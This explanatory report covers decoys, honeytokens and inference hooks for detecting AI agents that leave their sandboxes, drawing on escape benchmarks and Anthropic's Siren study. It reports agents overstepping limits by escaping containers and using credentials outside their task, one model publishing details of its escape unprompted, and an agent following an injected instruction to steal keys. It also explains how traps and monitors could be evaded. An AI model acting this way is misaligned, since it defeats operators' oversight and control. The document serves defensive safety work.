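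The wording of the warning may matter too. The Tularosa warning was vague, but in an earlier pilot study, researchers told participants specifically to expect decoys, and this slowed their first moves. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expect that telling attackers which product was in use, or where the decoys were, would make the traps less effective.

The participants also had little reason to fear setting off an alarm. The instructions cast them as a stealthy hacking group, but nobody would arrest them or even end their session if they touched a decoy. The authors accept that real attackers would have more reason to avoid one. The experiment shows that knowing about traps doesn't necessarily help an intruder, but it is weaker evidence about a spy who would rather withdraw than risk discovery.

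Later work mostly agrees with these results. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), which draws on the Tularosa data, reports that red-teamers who believed deception was in use were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt and to become frustrated. *The Moonraker Study* (2020), by Shade, Rogers and colleagues, tested a different kind of deception, in which the computer returned false answers to certain commands. None of the participants knew about it. Those who encountered the deception were less likely to steal the target data than those who didn't, and those who succeeded took longer.

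In *Decoys in Cybersecurity*, Aggarwal, Du and colleagues (2021) varied how the machines looked. Attackers launched more attacks on honeypots and took more data from them when the defenders had disguised the honeypots' features. Disguising the real machines as well brought no further gain.

*A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) applies a simulation to several of these studies, but it adds little evidence because its values for belief and scepticism were chosen by hand. The warned Tularosa group was given a scepticism of 0.6 and the other group 0.4. The model assumes that the warning makes people less likely to engage with decoys. That fits the number of logins but not the total number of alerts, which went up.

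### From human intruders to AI agents

The principle behind all these traps, that no legitimate activity should touch the bait, also applies to AI. An AI agent is more like the hospital employee than Berferd, because it has permission to be inside the system and its task may take it through many files. Spitzner expected honeytokens to be most useful against such insiders, but he warned that an insider may touch one out of confusion. Stoll's file permissions suggest that there would be fewer accidental alerts if the bait were behind a restriction that the task gives the agent no reason to bypass.

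The builder of a container has more control than Stoll or Cheswick did. Their intruders had other computers and could compare what they saw there with the bait. Cheswick could only hope that Berferd would excuse the contradictions he noticed. A container's builder chooses every file and network reply the agent receives, and can remove access to anything that would expose the bait. Cheswick also recommended using a machine with real security holes, which is easier to provide safely today by putting a weak container inside a hardened one.

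The builder can also repeat the same test with and without the bait if the model keeps no memory between runs, whereas a person who has discovered a trap will remember it. Repetition makes the results much more precise. In the Tularosa group with decoys and no warning, 22 of 30 people tried to log in to a decoy, which is 73 per cent with a margin of error of about plus or minus 16 percentage points. If a model did so in 73 per cent of 3,000 independent runs, the margin would be about 1.6 points. However, that figure would describe only one model in one scene, while the Tularosa figure covers 30 people with different skills and habits.

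This lack of variety makes copies of a model a harder opponent in one respect. Suppose a decoy fools nine intruders in ten. The chance that ten people attacking independently all see through it is one in ten billion, but for ten copies of a model that share whatever allows them to recognise it, the chance could be as high as one in ten. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues find it reassuring that a decoy one hacking group has learned to avoid can still catch others, but a company that runs thousands of copies of one model can't rely on that.

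Some of what slowed the red-teamers may not affect an AI. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021), which added decoys to a simulator for training automated attackers, explains that human attackers tend to assume a decoy is real, even against the evidence, because most things on a network are real. An AI may or may not share this habit, and it doesn't get tired after a long day of failed attacks. It also works much faster, so a decoy that delays a person for an afternoon might delay an agent for only a few minutes. The builder of a container should therefore rely on a decoy to raise the alarm rather than to slow the AI down.

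## How does a trap inside an AI's container work, from bait to shutdown?

Even a trap that only has to raise an alarm depends on five steps. The agent has to come across the bait, a sensor has to register the contact, and the alert has to leave by a route the agent can't block. Someone then has to find out which run triggered the alert and stop that run. If each step works nine times in ten, and they fail independently, the trap works only about 59 per cent of the time.

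### Bait and trigger

Stoll's intruder read the planted memos because they seemed to contain what he was looking for. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) argues that AI agents are at least as easy to bait, because they also have objectives and pursue them doggedly.

Agents are good at finding planted credentials. *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test in which GitGuardian researchers hid nine credentials in a simulated code repository, some in old versions of files and on side branches. They sent in an agent running on ARTEX, an open-source framework for automated security testing that criminals also use. In every run in which the agent investigated the repository, it found eight of the nine. It started searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when it was told only to do a security assessment, with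 no mention of credentials. It recovered one key from the repository's history that had been deleted in the very next version.

The model then declined to use the credentials it had found. In all of those runs, reading the credentials would have set off an alarm on reading but not an alarm on use. Reading credentials is also a normal part of a security assessment, so the first alarm would have been weak evidence of misconduct.

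A builder can detect more easily when an AI uses a fake key than when it reads one. A fake Amazon key needs no sensor in the container, because Amazon logs each attempt to use it. To detect reading, the builder has to set up monitoring. The host computer can record each time a program opens the file that holds the key, or a filter can search for the key in the text sent to the model.

Ready-made decoy documents may not work on agents. Zeltser recommends Word and PDF files that raise an alarm when an attacker opens them. Such files usually work by making the program that displays them contact an outside server. An agent that extracts the text with a simple command may never trigger the alarm, and a container without network access would block the signal anyway.

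A single piece of bait can have several triggers. Zeltser gives an example in *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers*, which uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools and data. His decoy poses as a password vault and offers two fake tools, one for reading secrets and one for querying a company database. A visitor who calls a tool, rather than just asking for the list, has made a deliberate choice, and the alert includes the exact request, such as a search for administrators' email addresses. The vault tool returns a fake Amazon key. If that key is itself a honeytoken, the defender gets another alert when someone tries it.

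### What the different traps detect

The table sets out the main kinds of trap for a container, including two that use no bait.

| Trap | What sets it off | What it can detect | A likely innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake credential | Someone tries the key or password | An attempt to gain access that the task didn't grant | A script that tries every credential it finds |
| Decoy file | A program opens or copies it | Searching beyond the files of the task | A broad text search |
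| Unique hostname or web address | A program looks up the name or fetches the page | Following a lead out of the workspace | A tool that checks every link |
| Decoy internal service | A connection, login or tool call | Exploration of the container's network | Software that connects to every service on a list |
| Integrity check | A protected file or setting changes | Tampering with the container or its monitors | A software update |
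| Internet probe | A test connection gets through | A hole in the network barrier | An engineer's change to the network rules |
| Weak spot leading to a nested sandbox | Activity appears in the outer sandbox | A crossing of the inner boundary | A routine command that happens to use the opening |

A unique hostname can serve as a tripwire even without internet access. To contact a server by name, a program must first ask a name server for its numerical address. A builder can invent a hostname for a database and write it in a single configuration file. Because the name appears nowhere else, any request for it very probably comes from something that has read the file and tried to connect. The operator of a closed container also runs its name server, so they can raise the alarm when the request arrives, even though there is no database to reach.

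An integrity check compares the container with a record of how it should look. Before the run, a program on the host computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each file and setting that no task should change. These might include the network rules, the list of shared folders and the monitoring software. The program recomputes the hashes during the run and raises an alarm if any differ. The check can't cover everything, because a coding agent changes files and installs packages as part of its work.

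An internet probe tests the container regardless of what the agent does. A program that the operator runs inside the container tries to reach an outside address and stops the run if it gets an answer. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from test environments, which show why this check is worth doing. According to Collab365's *Anthropic makes agent evaluations stop on sandbox escape*, the company's revised procedure includes escape checks before each run.

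A probe tests only the routes it tries. Tracebit, which sells canaries, notes that the agents in the OpenAI incident of July 2026 got out of their network sandbox through Artifactory, a server that stores software packages. A probe that tried only a direct connection would probably have found the barrier intact.

A weak spot tests how the agent behaves at the container's boundary, and it must lead somewhere safe. In Anthropic's Siren test, an agent that breaks out lands in a second sandbox with no connection to the real world, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026).

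### Getting the alert out

Babcock and colleagues wanted a boundary between an AI and its tripwires. Much of the software that developers use to restrain agents lacks this boundary because it runs in the same program as the agent. In *Hard Stop*, a commentary on a paper by José Luis Pino, Redreamality (2026) argues that an agent can undo any such control by altering the running program. The sensor and the off switch should therefore be on the host or farther from the agent.

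Alerts can arrive late when they have to pass through a distant system. Those for the Amazon keys that Thinkst's free service generates go through Amazon's logs first, which Zeltser says takes 2 to 30 minutes. That delay would be acceptable against a human intruder who spends days in a network, but AI agents work much faster.

Amazon recorded one such agent on a decoy MCP server. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) (roughly, "An AI agent tried to hack a fake AWS server") reports that the agent took 348 milliseconds to pick out the tool that supplied fake cloud credentials, and tested them within ten seconds. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, about one every eight seconds. At that pace, an agent takes about 15 more actions before an alert delayed by two minutes arrives, and more than 200 before one delayed by thirty minutes.

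Simple automated attacks can be as quick. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an operator who stole 53 fake Amazon keys from the security researcher's decoy machines over six days and tried to use them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of each theft.

A container's operator can avoid the delay by running an imitation of the cloud service on the container's own network and sending the agent's requests to it. The alert is then almost immediate, but the imitation has to give convincing answers, which Cheswick found hard even for one intruder.

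The operator hears nothing when the agent behaves well, and also hears nothing when the alarm is broken. The sensor should send a regular signal that it is working, and the host should stop the run if the signal fails to arrive. Testing the whole trap in advance also helps. *Six results from building agent containment* describes a ledger that added up an agent's risky actions across sessions. The ledger passed 24 tests, but its developer later found that it could never have fired. A better test would touch the bait from inside the container and time how long the run takes to stop.

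When an agent calls a decoy tool, the resulting alert includes text that the agent wrote. Zeltser advises defenders to clean this text before forwarding it to a chat channel or security software, because an attacker could hide instructions in it. Babcock and colleagues had the same worry about log files.

### Finding the right run

If ten thousand runs share one fake key, an alert shows only that one of them leaked it. The usual fix is to generate a different fake key for each run and record outside the container which key belongs to which run. Tracebit proposes this for Kubernetes, a system that manages large numbers of containers. Each pod (a small group of containers that run together) would get its own fake, or "canary", credentials, so any use of them would identify the pod.

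Dreadnode's *Honeytoken Probing (RCE & Data Exfil)*, the documentation for a security testing tool, describes tokens that combine a fixed label, the name of the assessment and a unique random string. This makes them easy to find in a long log. The label contains the word "CANARY", which is fine for proving that data can leak but would spoil the token as bait for an agent that might be suspicious. A builder can instead keep the same information on the list outside the container and give the agent a token that looks like an ordinary key.

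Unique tokens can also link a theft to later activity from a different address. In one theft that hrbrmstr recorded, the attempt to use the stolen key came from a machine that had never touched his decoys, so only the key could connect the two. An escaped agent might likewise act from a computer its operators don't know about.

A token shows where the bait came from, but not necessarily who used it. If agents can exchange messages or share storage, one may read the key and another try it. An engineer who copies a log to her laptop and tests a key she finds in it will also trigger the alarm.

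A token that the operator issued is better evidence of an agent's origin than the agent's own answers, though the answers may give investigators leads. Thinkst has built a decoy web service, Agent Provocateur, that offers visiting agents help with their objectives and asks them questions, such as which systems they plan to approach next and what user name they are running under. In one case the agent supplied an identifying key it had made up.

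### Halt, freeze and reset

Once the operator knows which run is responsible, the quickest response is to kill the agent's programs, but this destroys whatever was only in memory, including evidence of what the agent was doing. To preserve that evidence, the host can pause a whole virtual machine and save a copy of its memory, which lets investigators see which programs the agent had started and which connections were open. They can then reset the container to a clean copy with new tokens.

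Freezing is also easier to automate, because a person can resume the run if the alarm was false. The response has to be automatic if agents work when nobody is watching. Redreamality writes that alerts left unread over a weekend don't work as an emergency stop.

Fully halting an agent requires freezing the container where its commands run as well as cutting off the model, which usually runs on different computers. Cutting off the model prevents new decisions but doesn't stop programs the agent has already started or scheduled. Clubic reports that the agent on Amazon's decoy set up scheduled tasks to keep its foothold. A program scheduled for midnight will still run even if the operator cut off the model at noon.

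Many systems also divide a job among several agents. The security firm NebuSec studied this in ARTEX, which by default runs three workers in parallel. According to @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする“ハッカーほいほい”が有能過ぎた* (roughly, "ARTEX brought down in three minutes"), one worker recorded a warning about a dangerous file, but another opened it anyway. NebuSec recommends passing on warnings immediately and being able to stop the whole group. If an operator freezes only the worker that touched the bait, the others may still act on what it found.

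Companies under attack can't freeze the attacker's computer, so some have tried to stop attacks with the bait itself. Tracebit hides a "context bomb" in its canaries, a short text meant to trigger the safety refusals of the attacker's model. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports 152 test runs with five models. Agents completed at least one attack path in 91 per cent of runs without the bombs and in 15 per cent with them. Thinkst doubts that this will last, because real attackers will almost certainly use models without such guardrails. A container's operator has less need for context bombs because they directly control both the container and the agent's access to the model.

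### Honeytokens with inference hooks

Developers have begun to use decoys for their own systems. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* cites honeypots in Anthropic's security programme and a Google DeepMind plan that proposes using them to detect misaligned agents. In its post of 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team pairs honeytokens with inference hooks and claims that the combination can catch and stop an agent that strays from its task or breaks out.

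A hook is code that runs automatically at a certain point in another program. Many hooks for agents check commands. *The agent was told to take the keys* (Churchill, 2026) describes a demonstration at a conference held by the security firm CrowdStrike. A hidden instruction in a text told a Claude Code agent to steal the Amazon credentials on its machine. The agent tried to do so, but a program monitoring its commands rated the attempt as critical and blocked it. Churchill stresses that the agent could not argue with the code that made this decision.

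An inference hook attaches to the calls made to the model, which is a useful place to look for a honeytoken such as a planted key. In each call, the agent's software sends the model the text of the job so far, including the results of recent commands, and the model replies with the next step. If the agent has just displayed a file that contains a planted key, the next call includes the key. The hook could recognise it and block the call, so that the model never acts on what the agent has read. The hook could also search the model's reply. A key in the text sent to the model suggests that the agent has read it, and the operator could log this. If the key appears in a command in the reply, the agent may be about to use it, and the operator could halt the agent.

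In this setup, the trigger, the alert and the halt are all outside the container. If each call carries a session identifier, the operator also knows which run to stop. The hook could keep working after an escape, because an agent on another machine still needs the model to decide what to do. If the agent reads a honeytoken on that machine, the token will normally pass through the same hook.

It would not help against an agent that had switched to a model outside the operator's control. A hook that looks for the exact characters of a key could also miss a key that never appears in the text, since an agent can write a short script that loads every password from a folder and tries each one without displaying it. Amazon's log would still record the attempt to use a fake cloud key, so it makes sense to combine the hook with a token that raises an alarm when it is used.

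### How often agents touch the bait

Companies that sell canaries have counted how often AI attackers run into them. In *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* (November 2026), Tracebit put agents running on AntiFox, a variant of ARTEX, into a replica of a corporate Amazon account with limited permissions and several possible routes of attack. Tracebit had also planted nine traps to mislead the agents, including a fake security report that described genuinely vulnerable resources as honeypots.

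The agents touched a canary in all 59 runs. For five of the six models, the median time to the first contact was under five minutes.

| Model | Runs | Median time to first canary contact | Runs that reached an objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 10 | 1 min 31 s | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 1 min 46 s | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | 2 min 43 s | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 10 | 3 min 54 s | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 10 | 4 min 6 s | 2 |
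| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 12 min 36 s | 0 |

Agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without traps and in 11 of 59 runs with them. The misleading material caused that difference, because nobody intervened in the experiment. The alarms would have added protection only if someone had acted on them in time. The one successful run with GPT-5.6 Cyber reached its objective in 12 minutes and 22 seconds. If that run had first touched a trap at the model's typical time, an operator would have had more than ten minutes to stop it, but an alert delayed by thirty minutes would have arrived too late.

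Tracebit has an interest in the result. Even taken at face value, 59 contacts in 59 runs are statistically consistent with a miss rate of up to about 5 per cent. Tracebit's earlier tests with context bombs also triggered canary alerts every time, according to Help Net Security, and Thinkst claims a 100 per cent contact rate for its decoys on its own test networks. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky of Ben-Gurion University, extends the idea with honeytokens that exploit specific weaknesses of language models to lure and expose AI attackers.

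The more important limitation is that all these agents had orders to attack or explore. An attacker searches widely because any credential or machine may offer a way in, and Tracebit attributes the agents' contact with decoys to the breadth of that search. An agent repairing a billing program has no such reason to look around, and it could leave its container by one convenient route without passing any bait. The results show that current AI attackers often don't avoid decoys, but not how often an agent doing ordinary work would encounter one if it left its container.

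NebuSec's experiments come a little closer to the situation in a container, although the agents were again attackers. @IT reports that ARTEX workers went beyond their assigned targets in only 6 of 36 runs. Some explored the container network they were running on and tried to log in to ARTEX's own database. Others contacted real websites and cloud services. A decoy database on the container network might have caught some of this exploration.

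### Where to put the bait

Keeping bait away from an agent's task can be hard. The GitGuardian test suggests that a coding agent may read anything in the repository it is working on, including deleted files, so the repository is a poor place for a trap that is triggered when a file is read. A builder can test where the bait is placed by running a few hundred ordinary tasks, then move any bait the agent touches.

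The bait must be somewhere an agent might go when it strays. Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon's cloud division, has noticed that agents try absurd things when their task is impossible, such as breaking out of sandboxes and looking for other keys (quoted in Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty*, 2026, roughly "Attacks on AI systems are growing fastest"). If he is right, the folders where programs usually keep credentials and the machines next to the one the agent needs are good places for bait, because a stuck agent is likely to look there next.

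Some bait has to be blocked off so that an agent doesn't trigger it in normal use. Zeltser warns that a decoy tool server in an agent's configuration file will cause constant false alarms, because the agent's software connects to every listed server when it starts. His solution is to leave the entry in the file but disable it in the settings. He is trying to catch outside attackers, but the same arrangement suits a container, because an agent has to get around the setting to connect to the server.

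The bait should also be believable. Zeltser recommends tool names that sound like a company's internal services, since generic ones look like bait. He notes elsewhere that researchers have catalogued features that identify tokens from Thinkst's service, and advises defenders who expect a sophisticated attacker to host their own.

*Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) supports this advice with an economic model in which an intruder finds a key that may be real or fake and can pay to check it before using it. The defender wants the intruder to be just willing to use the key, but an intruder who is just willing also gains the most from checking. Gans finds that in some conditions cheaper checking reduces alarms without reducing attacks on the real keys, so fewer alarms don't necessarily mean less danger. Any way of testing the bait should therefore raise the alarm itself, because otherwise the agent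 can discover the trap without being detected.

### Four traps around a coding agent

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a date error in its billing program. The agent may change the files in one folder, run the tests and install approved packages. It works in a container that has no internet access and runs inside a hardened virtual machine. The builder sets four traps, each farther from the agent's folder than the last, and creates new tokens for each run.

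The nearest bait is a file of old cloud credentials in the home directory, just outside the project. Opening it is weak evidence of misbehavior, because a search for every file that contains the word "date" might open it too. The operator therefore records the event and lets the run continue. If the agent then tries to use the credentials, it has sought access that nobody gave it, and the host freezes the run.

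The next trap is a decoy database called "billing-archive" on the container's internal network, which neither the task nor the program mentions. A brief connection may come from a test that scans for databases, but a login attempt means the agent is probably looking for data outside its assignment. If it logs in with the password from the old credentials file, the two alarms together show that it kept the password and tried it elsewhere. The agent may only have wanted old invoices to test the repair. It has not got past the barriers, but its instructions or permissions may need to change.

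At the container's boundary, the builder leaves a shared folder that seems to lead to the host computer but actually leads to the hardened virtual machine. If the agent writes a file there and gets it to run, it has crossed the boundary. The host then immediately freezes everything, whatever the agent's purpose was.

The last trap is a fake package server on the public internet. Its address and password are in a file that the agent can reach only from the outer virtual machine. Tracebit sells such sensors and suggests giving each agent its own credentials. If someone presents this run's password to the server, information from the run has got through both barriers. The company running the agent should then stop every run that uses the same container design, because the other containers probably have the same hole.

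The order of the alarms is also informative. If the package server receives the password and none of the nearer traps has gone off, the agent may have found a route the builder overlooked, the nearer sensors may have failed, or an engineer may have leaked the password. If an agent on its way out had an even chance of touching each of the three nearer traps, it would miss all of them one time in eight if the chances were independent, and more often if whatever lets it avoid one also helps with the others. Babcock and colleagues recommended combining dissimilar containment mechanisms for a similar reason. Here the sensors are a file log, a database, the outer virtual machine and a distant server, so no single fault is likely to disable them all.

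None of these alarms shows what caused the behaviour. *Honeypots for AI Agents* points out that agents can install unsigned, unscanned add-ons from the internet. A malicious add-on might send the agent to the credentials file, in which case retraining the model would be the wrong remedy.

### Decoys on the open internet

The fake package server can catch only agents that have carried its password out of a container. A forum post by a user called Ozyrus, *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots*, proposes a broader set of decoys for AI agents that have already escaped human control, whoever built them. The decoys would offer things that such an agent would want and ordinary businesses would not, such as computing power without identity checks. Some would be obvious and others well hidden. If there were activity only at the obvious ones, the danger would still be at an early stage. Contact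 with the hidden ones would be a sign that more capable agents were at large. Ozyrus wanted to set up the decoys while few such agents existed, to learn what normal activity looks like.

The post concedes that a superintelligent AI would probably recognise the decoys. Commenters added that the discussion might end up in the training data of the AI the decoys were meant to catch. Ozyrus replied that the decoys are for early, less capable agents, which would waste resources avoiding suspected traps.

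A more immediate difficulty is telling who has made contact with a decoy. Criminals also want computing power without identity checks. Amazon's decoy network, MadPot, has tens of thousands of sensors and records almost two billion malicious interactions a day, according to Clubic. Amazon claims only moderate confidence that an agent that performed 94 actions on one of its decoys was acting autonomously. Even if it was, a person may have launched it for a criminal purpose, rather than it having escaped its developers. A password planted inside a container avoids most of this confusion, because hardly anyone could know it without having been in contact with that container.

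## What do AI agents do when a way out is left open?

Researchers have tested separately whether agents can escape a container and whether they choose to. For SandboxEscapeBench, the University of Oxford and the British AI Security Institute told agents to break out and counted how often they succeeded. For Siren, Anthropic counted how often its agents left without permission.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), a paper on the difficulty of testing agents' security skills, calls the limits built into an environment *outer protections* and the limits that alignment places on an agent's behaviour *inner protections*. Tests of escape skill challenge the outer protections. Siren deliberately removes part of the outer protections to test the inner ones.

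### Escaping on request

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tasks in which an agent gets a command line inside a container and has to read a text file on the machine outside it. The agent is told that it is in a container and has to get out, but it isn't told what the flaw is. It proves its escape by submitting the text of the file, so nobody has to judge whether an attempt counts.

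Every container has a publicly documented type of flaw. Four tasks involve the software that manages large groups of containers, eight involve the software that starts and isolates each container, and six involve the kernel, the core of the operating system, which a container shares with its host. Some flaws are careless settings, and others are bugs that an update would have fixed. An expert graded the difficulty of each task from 1 to 5 by how long a specialist would need, and two others checked the grades.

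In the first results, published in March 2026, each model had five attempts at each task. Large models usually succeeded at the two easiest levels, which would take a specialist less than half an hour. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40 per cent of runs, and no model solved a task at level 4 or 5. Across all tasks, GPT-5 escaped in 50 per cent of runs, Opus 4.5 in 49 per cent, and the smaller Claude Haiku in 18 per cent. Success rates rose steadily as the researchers let the models process more text. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

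The easy tasks matter most for anyone who runs agents because, as AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* points out, the same configuration mistakes easily arise in developers' tools and hastily built test systems. The benchmark's builders made some themselves, and during development models found four unintended ways out, two of them through default login details left in the outer virtual machine.

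The results were soon out of date. Within two months, Marchand and colleagues tested several newer models, and Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every task. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. However, the researchers let the newer models process up to 100 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2.5 million for the older ones, so some of the improvement probably comes from the larger budget.

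Mythos Preview escaped in about 84 per cent of its 90 runs, which consisted of five attempts at each of 18 tasks. In all 14 failures, the model crashed the container or the virtual machine around it while trying to exploit a flaw. The crashes in the newer models' runs typically came about a tenth of the way through the attempt. Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures partly because a crash in a real system would attract attention and end the agent's work. An operator could therefore treat an unexplained crash as a tripwire that needs no bait, though it would miss escapes that don't cause a crash.

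The benchmark otherwise provides little evidence about whether escaping agents would set off alarms, because the agents weren't monitored and had no need to avoid detection. A model that escapes in every task might still trigger many traps on the way.

A model's score on a test of skill can partly reflect its reluctance to do the task. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27 per cent of runs, far less often than the older GPT-5. It refused four of the 18 tasks at the outset, used refusal-like language in about 46 per cent of its runs, and stopped working before its budget ran out in 92 per cent of its failures. Opus 4.5 never stopped early. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent, but unwillingness could explain part of the difference. If so, GPT-5.2 might escape more often with a different prompt.

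### Leaving without being asked

A single run can show both what a model is able to do and what it chooses to do unprompted. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user instructed an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from a sandbox, according to Futurism. The model escaped, and the researcher in charge learned of it from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model then published details of what it had done on several obscure public websites, as Tech Newsday reports in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing*.

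Other tests of agents also start with a request. UK Government BEIS's *SandboxBench* includes four challenges that an agent passes by finding planted credentials. RedCode, one of several benchmarks surveyed in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), comes closer to testing willingness. Its more than 4,000 cases test whether an agent will write or run code already known to be risky. An agent that runs such code when asked may never look for a way out of its container.

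Siren lets the agent decide whether to use the way out. Kaviani told Wired that models would keep getting better at finding unknown flaws, and that the question would become whether they could resist temptation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026; roughly, "Anthropic set traps for its AI agents to see if they escape"). If patching can't close every hole in time, an agent that declines to use them gives some protection against those nobody has found.

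### How Siren tempts an agent

Each Siren scenario combines a weakened sandbox, a task, bait and text that makes the bait more attractive. Anthropic built 26 sandboxes with five common kinds of isolation tool, from light separation between programs to full virtual machines. Every sandbox has a configuration mistake or a publicly known vulnerability. The researchers chose flaws that are easy to find, because an agent might otherwise stay inside for lack of skill.

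The tasks are routine software or system maintenance. In some of them, the agent must either leave the sandbox or stop before finishing. The bait outside the sandbox is a credential, an important file or a service that imitates the internet, and it would help with the task.

Suppose an agent has to repair a nightly backup that needs a password stored outside the sandbox, in a folder on the host. A mistake in the settings lets the agent open that folder. The agent's instructions might stress that the company must not lose another night's data, or tell it to search everywhere before reporting failure, but they don't give it permission to leave the sandbox.

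Anthropic used Claude to write and test these tempting texts. AI judges then discarded any that seemed unrealistic or that authorised the agent to go outside. Removing the texts that gave permission is important to the result because an agent that leaves with permission has done nothing wrong.

The combinations produced more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, the same for every model, and all ran inside a hardened outer sandbox. The six models tested were Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic switched off the safeguards that accompany its released products to observe the models' own behaviour.

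### Looking, using and misusing

Siren has three measures. An agent has *reached outside* if it looked at, accessed or tried to access anything beyond the sandbox. It has *used* the bait if it did something with what it found. That use is *misaligned* if no reasonable reading of the scenario allows it. Anthropic is most worried about misaligned use.

In the backup example, listing the contents of the host's folder would count as reaching outside. Copying a harmless setting from a file there would count as use, but someone might reasonably think the task covered it. Logging in with another service's administrator password would probably be misaligned use.

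The four recent models (the three 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2) reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios, but misaligned use occurred in only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent, or about 10 to 27 of 1,700 scenarios. The rate of misaligned use was 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 per cent, or roughly 440 scenarios, for Mythos 5.

Some coverage mixed up the measures. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic built a trap for AI models and checked whether they would break prohibitions") gives 0.6 to 1.6 per cent as the rate at which recent models tried to leave. The actual rate of leaving or trying to leave was at least 13 times higher. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) (roughly, "Anthropic launches the Siren honeypot system") warns against this confusion.

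Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports how often models used outside material in a separate set of more than 1,800 scenarios. The rate was 39 per cent for Mythos 5, 5.1 per cent for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

When recent Claude models reached outside in a Siren scenario, misaligned use followed about 2 to 8 per cent of the time. An alarm that went off as soon as an agent reached outside would therefore mostly catch agents that did nothing worse.

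Clubic describes a typical case of misaligned use in which the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and uses it to run a command, convinced that its task allows this. The researchers take this as a sign that the model puts its task ahead of safety. A monitor that searched the agent's reasoning for an escape plan might find nothing, because the agent has no such plan, but a honeytoken that raises an alarm when used would still catch it.

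### The wording that sent agents outside

Anthropic reran the scenarios with parts of the tempting text removed. Faisal reports that removing the deadlines and the warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. The rate fell by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models when Anthropic removed phrases that gave the model broad authority over its machine and phrases that told it to search thoroughly and report what it had checked.

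That accounts for nearly all the times the recent models reached outside. Even the one that did so most often reached outside in only 32 per cent of scenarios. If the comparison started from the same rates, at least three of the four recent models would have reached outside in no more than 9 per cent of scenarios once the phrases were removed.

The agents therefore seem to have reached outside the container mostly because someone had told them to look everywhere, and much less because they were under pressure. One could reasonably object that an agent with broad authority over "its machine" may not know where that machine ends, so looking outside it is a mistake about scope. This weakens the case for treating the behavior as misconduct, but the finding is still useful because people who write instructions for real agents also tell them to be thorough and give them full control of a machine.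 If the container has a hole, such instructions can lead an agent to go through it.

### Rules, reports and command checks

The easiest remedy was to tell the models where the boundary was. Anthropic added six rules and a description of the sandbox to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before its task. The rules forbid the agent to read the host's files outside its workspace, use credentials unrelated to the task or send data to unapproved destinations. The agent must also stop and say so if the task needs something it hasn't received. With these instructions, the models reached outside the boundary 68 to 96 per cent less often.

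The rules worked much better on the recent models. With the rules in place, those models went outside in about 2 per cent of scenarios or fewer, while Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter. Since the rules cut every model's rate by at least 68 per cent, Mythos 5 must have gone outside in roughly 70 per cent of scenarios or more without them. A written rule depends on the model's willingness to follow it, and is least reliable with the models most likely to go outside.

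Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting flaws to the people who run the sandbox. Without it, an agent with an impossible task would have to either use the flaw or give up. Another tool showed the agent whether a different model had already reported the flaw.

The last measure was auto mode, a filter in many of Anthropic's products that checks each command before it runs. In *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, Cross (2026) reports that it blocked 96 to 100 per cent of the cases of misaligned use when tested offline on commands from finished runs. Such a test can't show what an agent would have tried after the filter stopped it. Anthropic also tuned the filter on the same scenarios and warns that it might miss more in unfamiliar ones.

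| Measure | Effect on reaching outside |
|---|---|
| None | 21–32% of scenarios in the recent models |
| Description of the sandbox and six rules | 68–96% less often; about 2% or less in the recent models |
| Tool for reporting flaws | 7–33 percentage points lower |
| Tools for reporting flaws and viewing earlier reports | 1.1–10% of scenarios in the recent models |
| Rules, tools and command filter together | 0–3.7% of scenarios in all six models |

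With everything combined, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1 per cent, or about two scenarios, in Mythos 5. Zero cases in 1,700 independent trials would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.18 per cent. The uncertainty here is larger, because the scenarios all come from the same 26 sandboxes and the filter had already been fitted to them.

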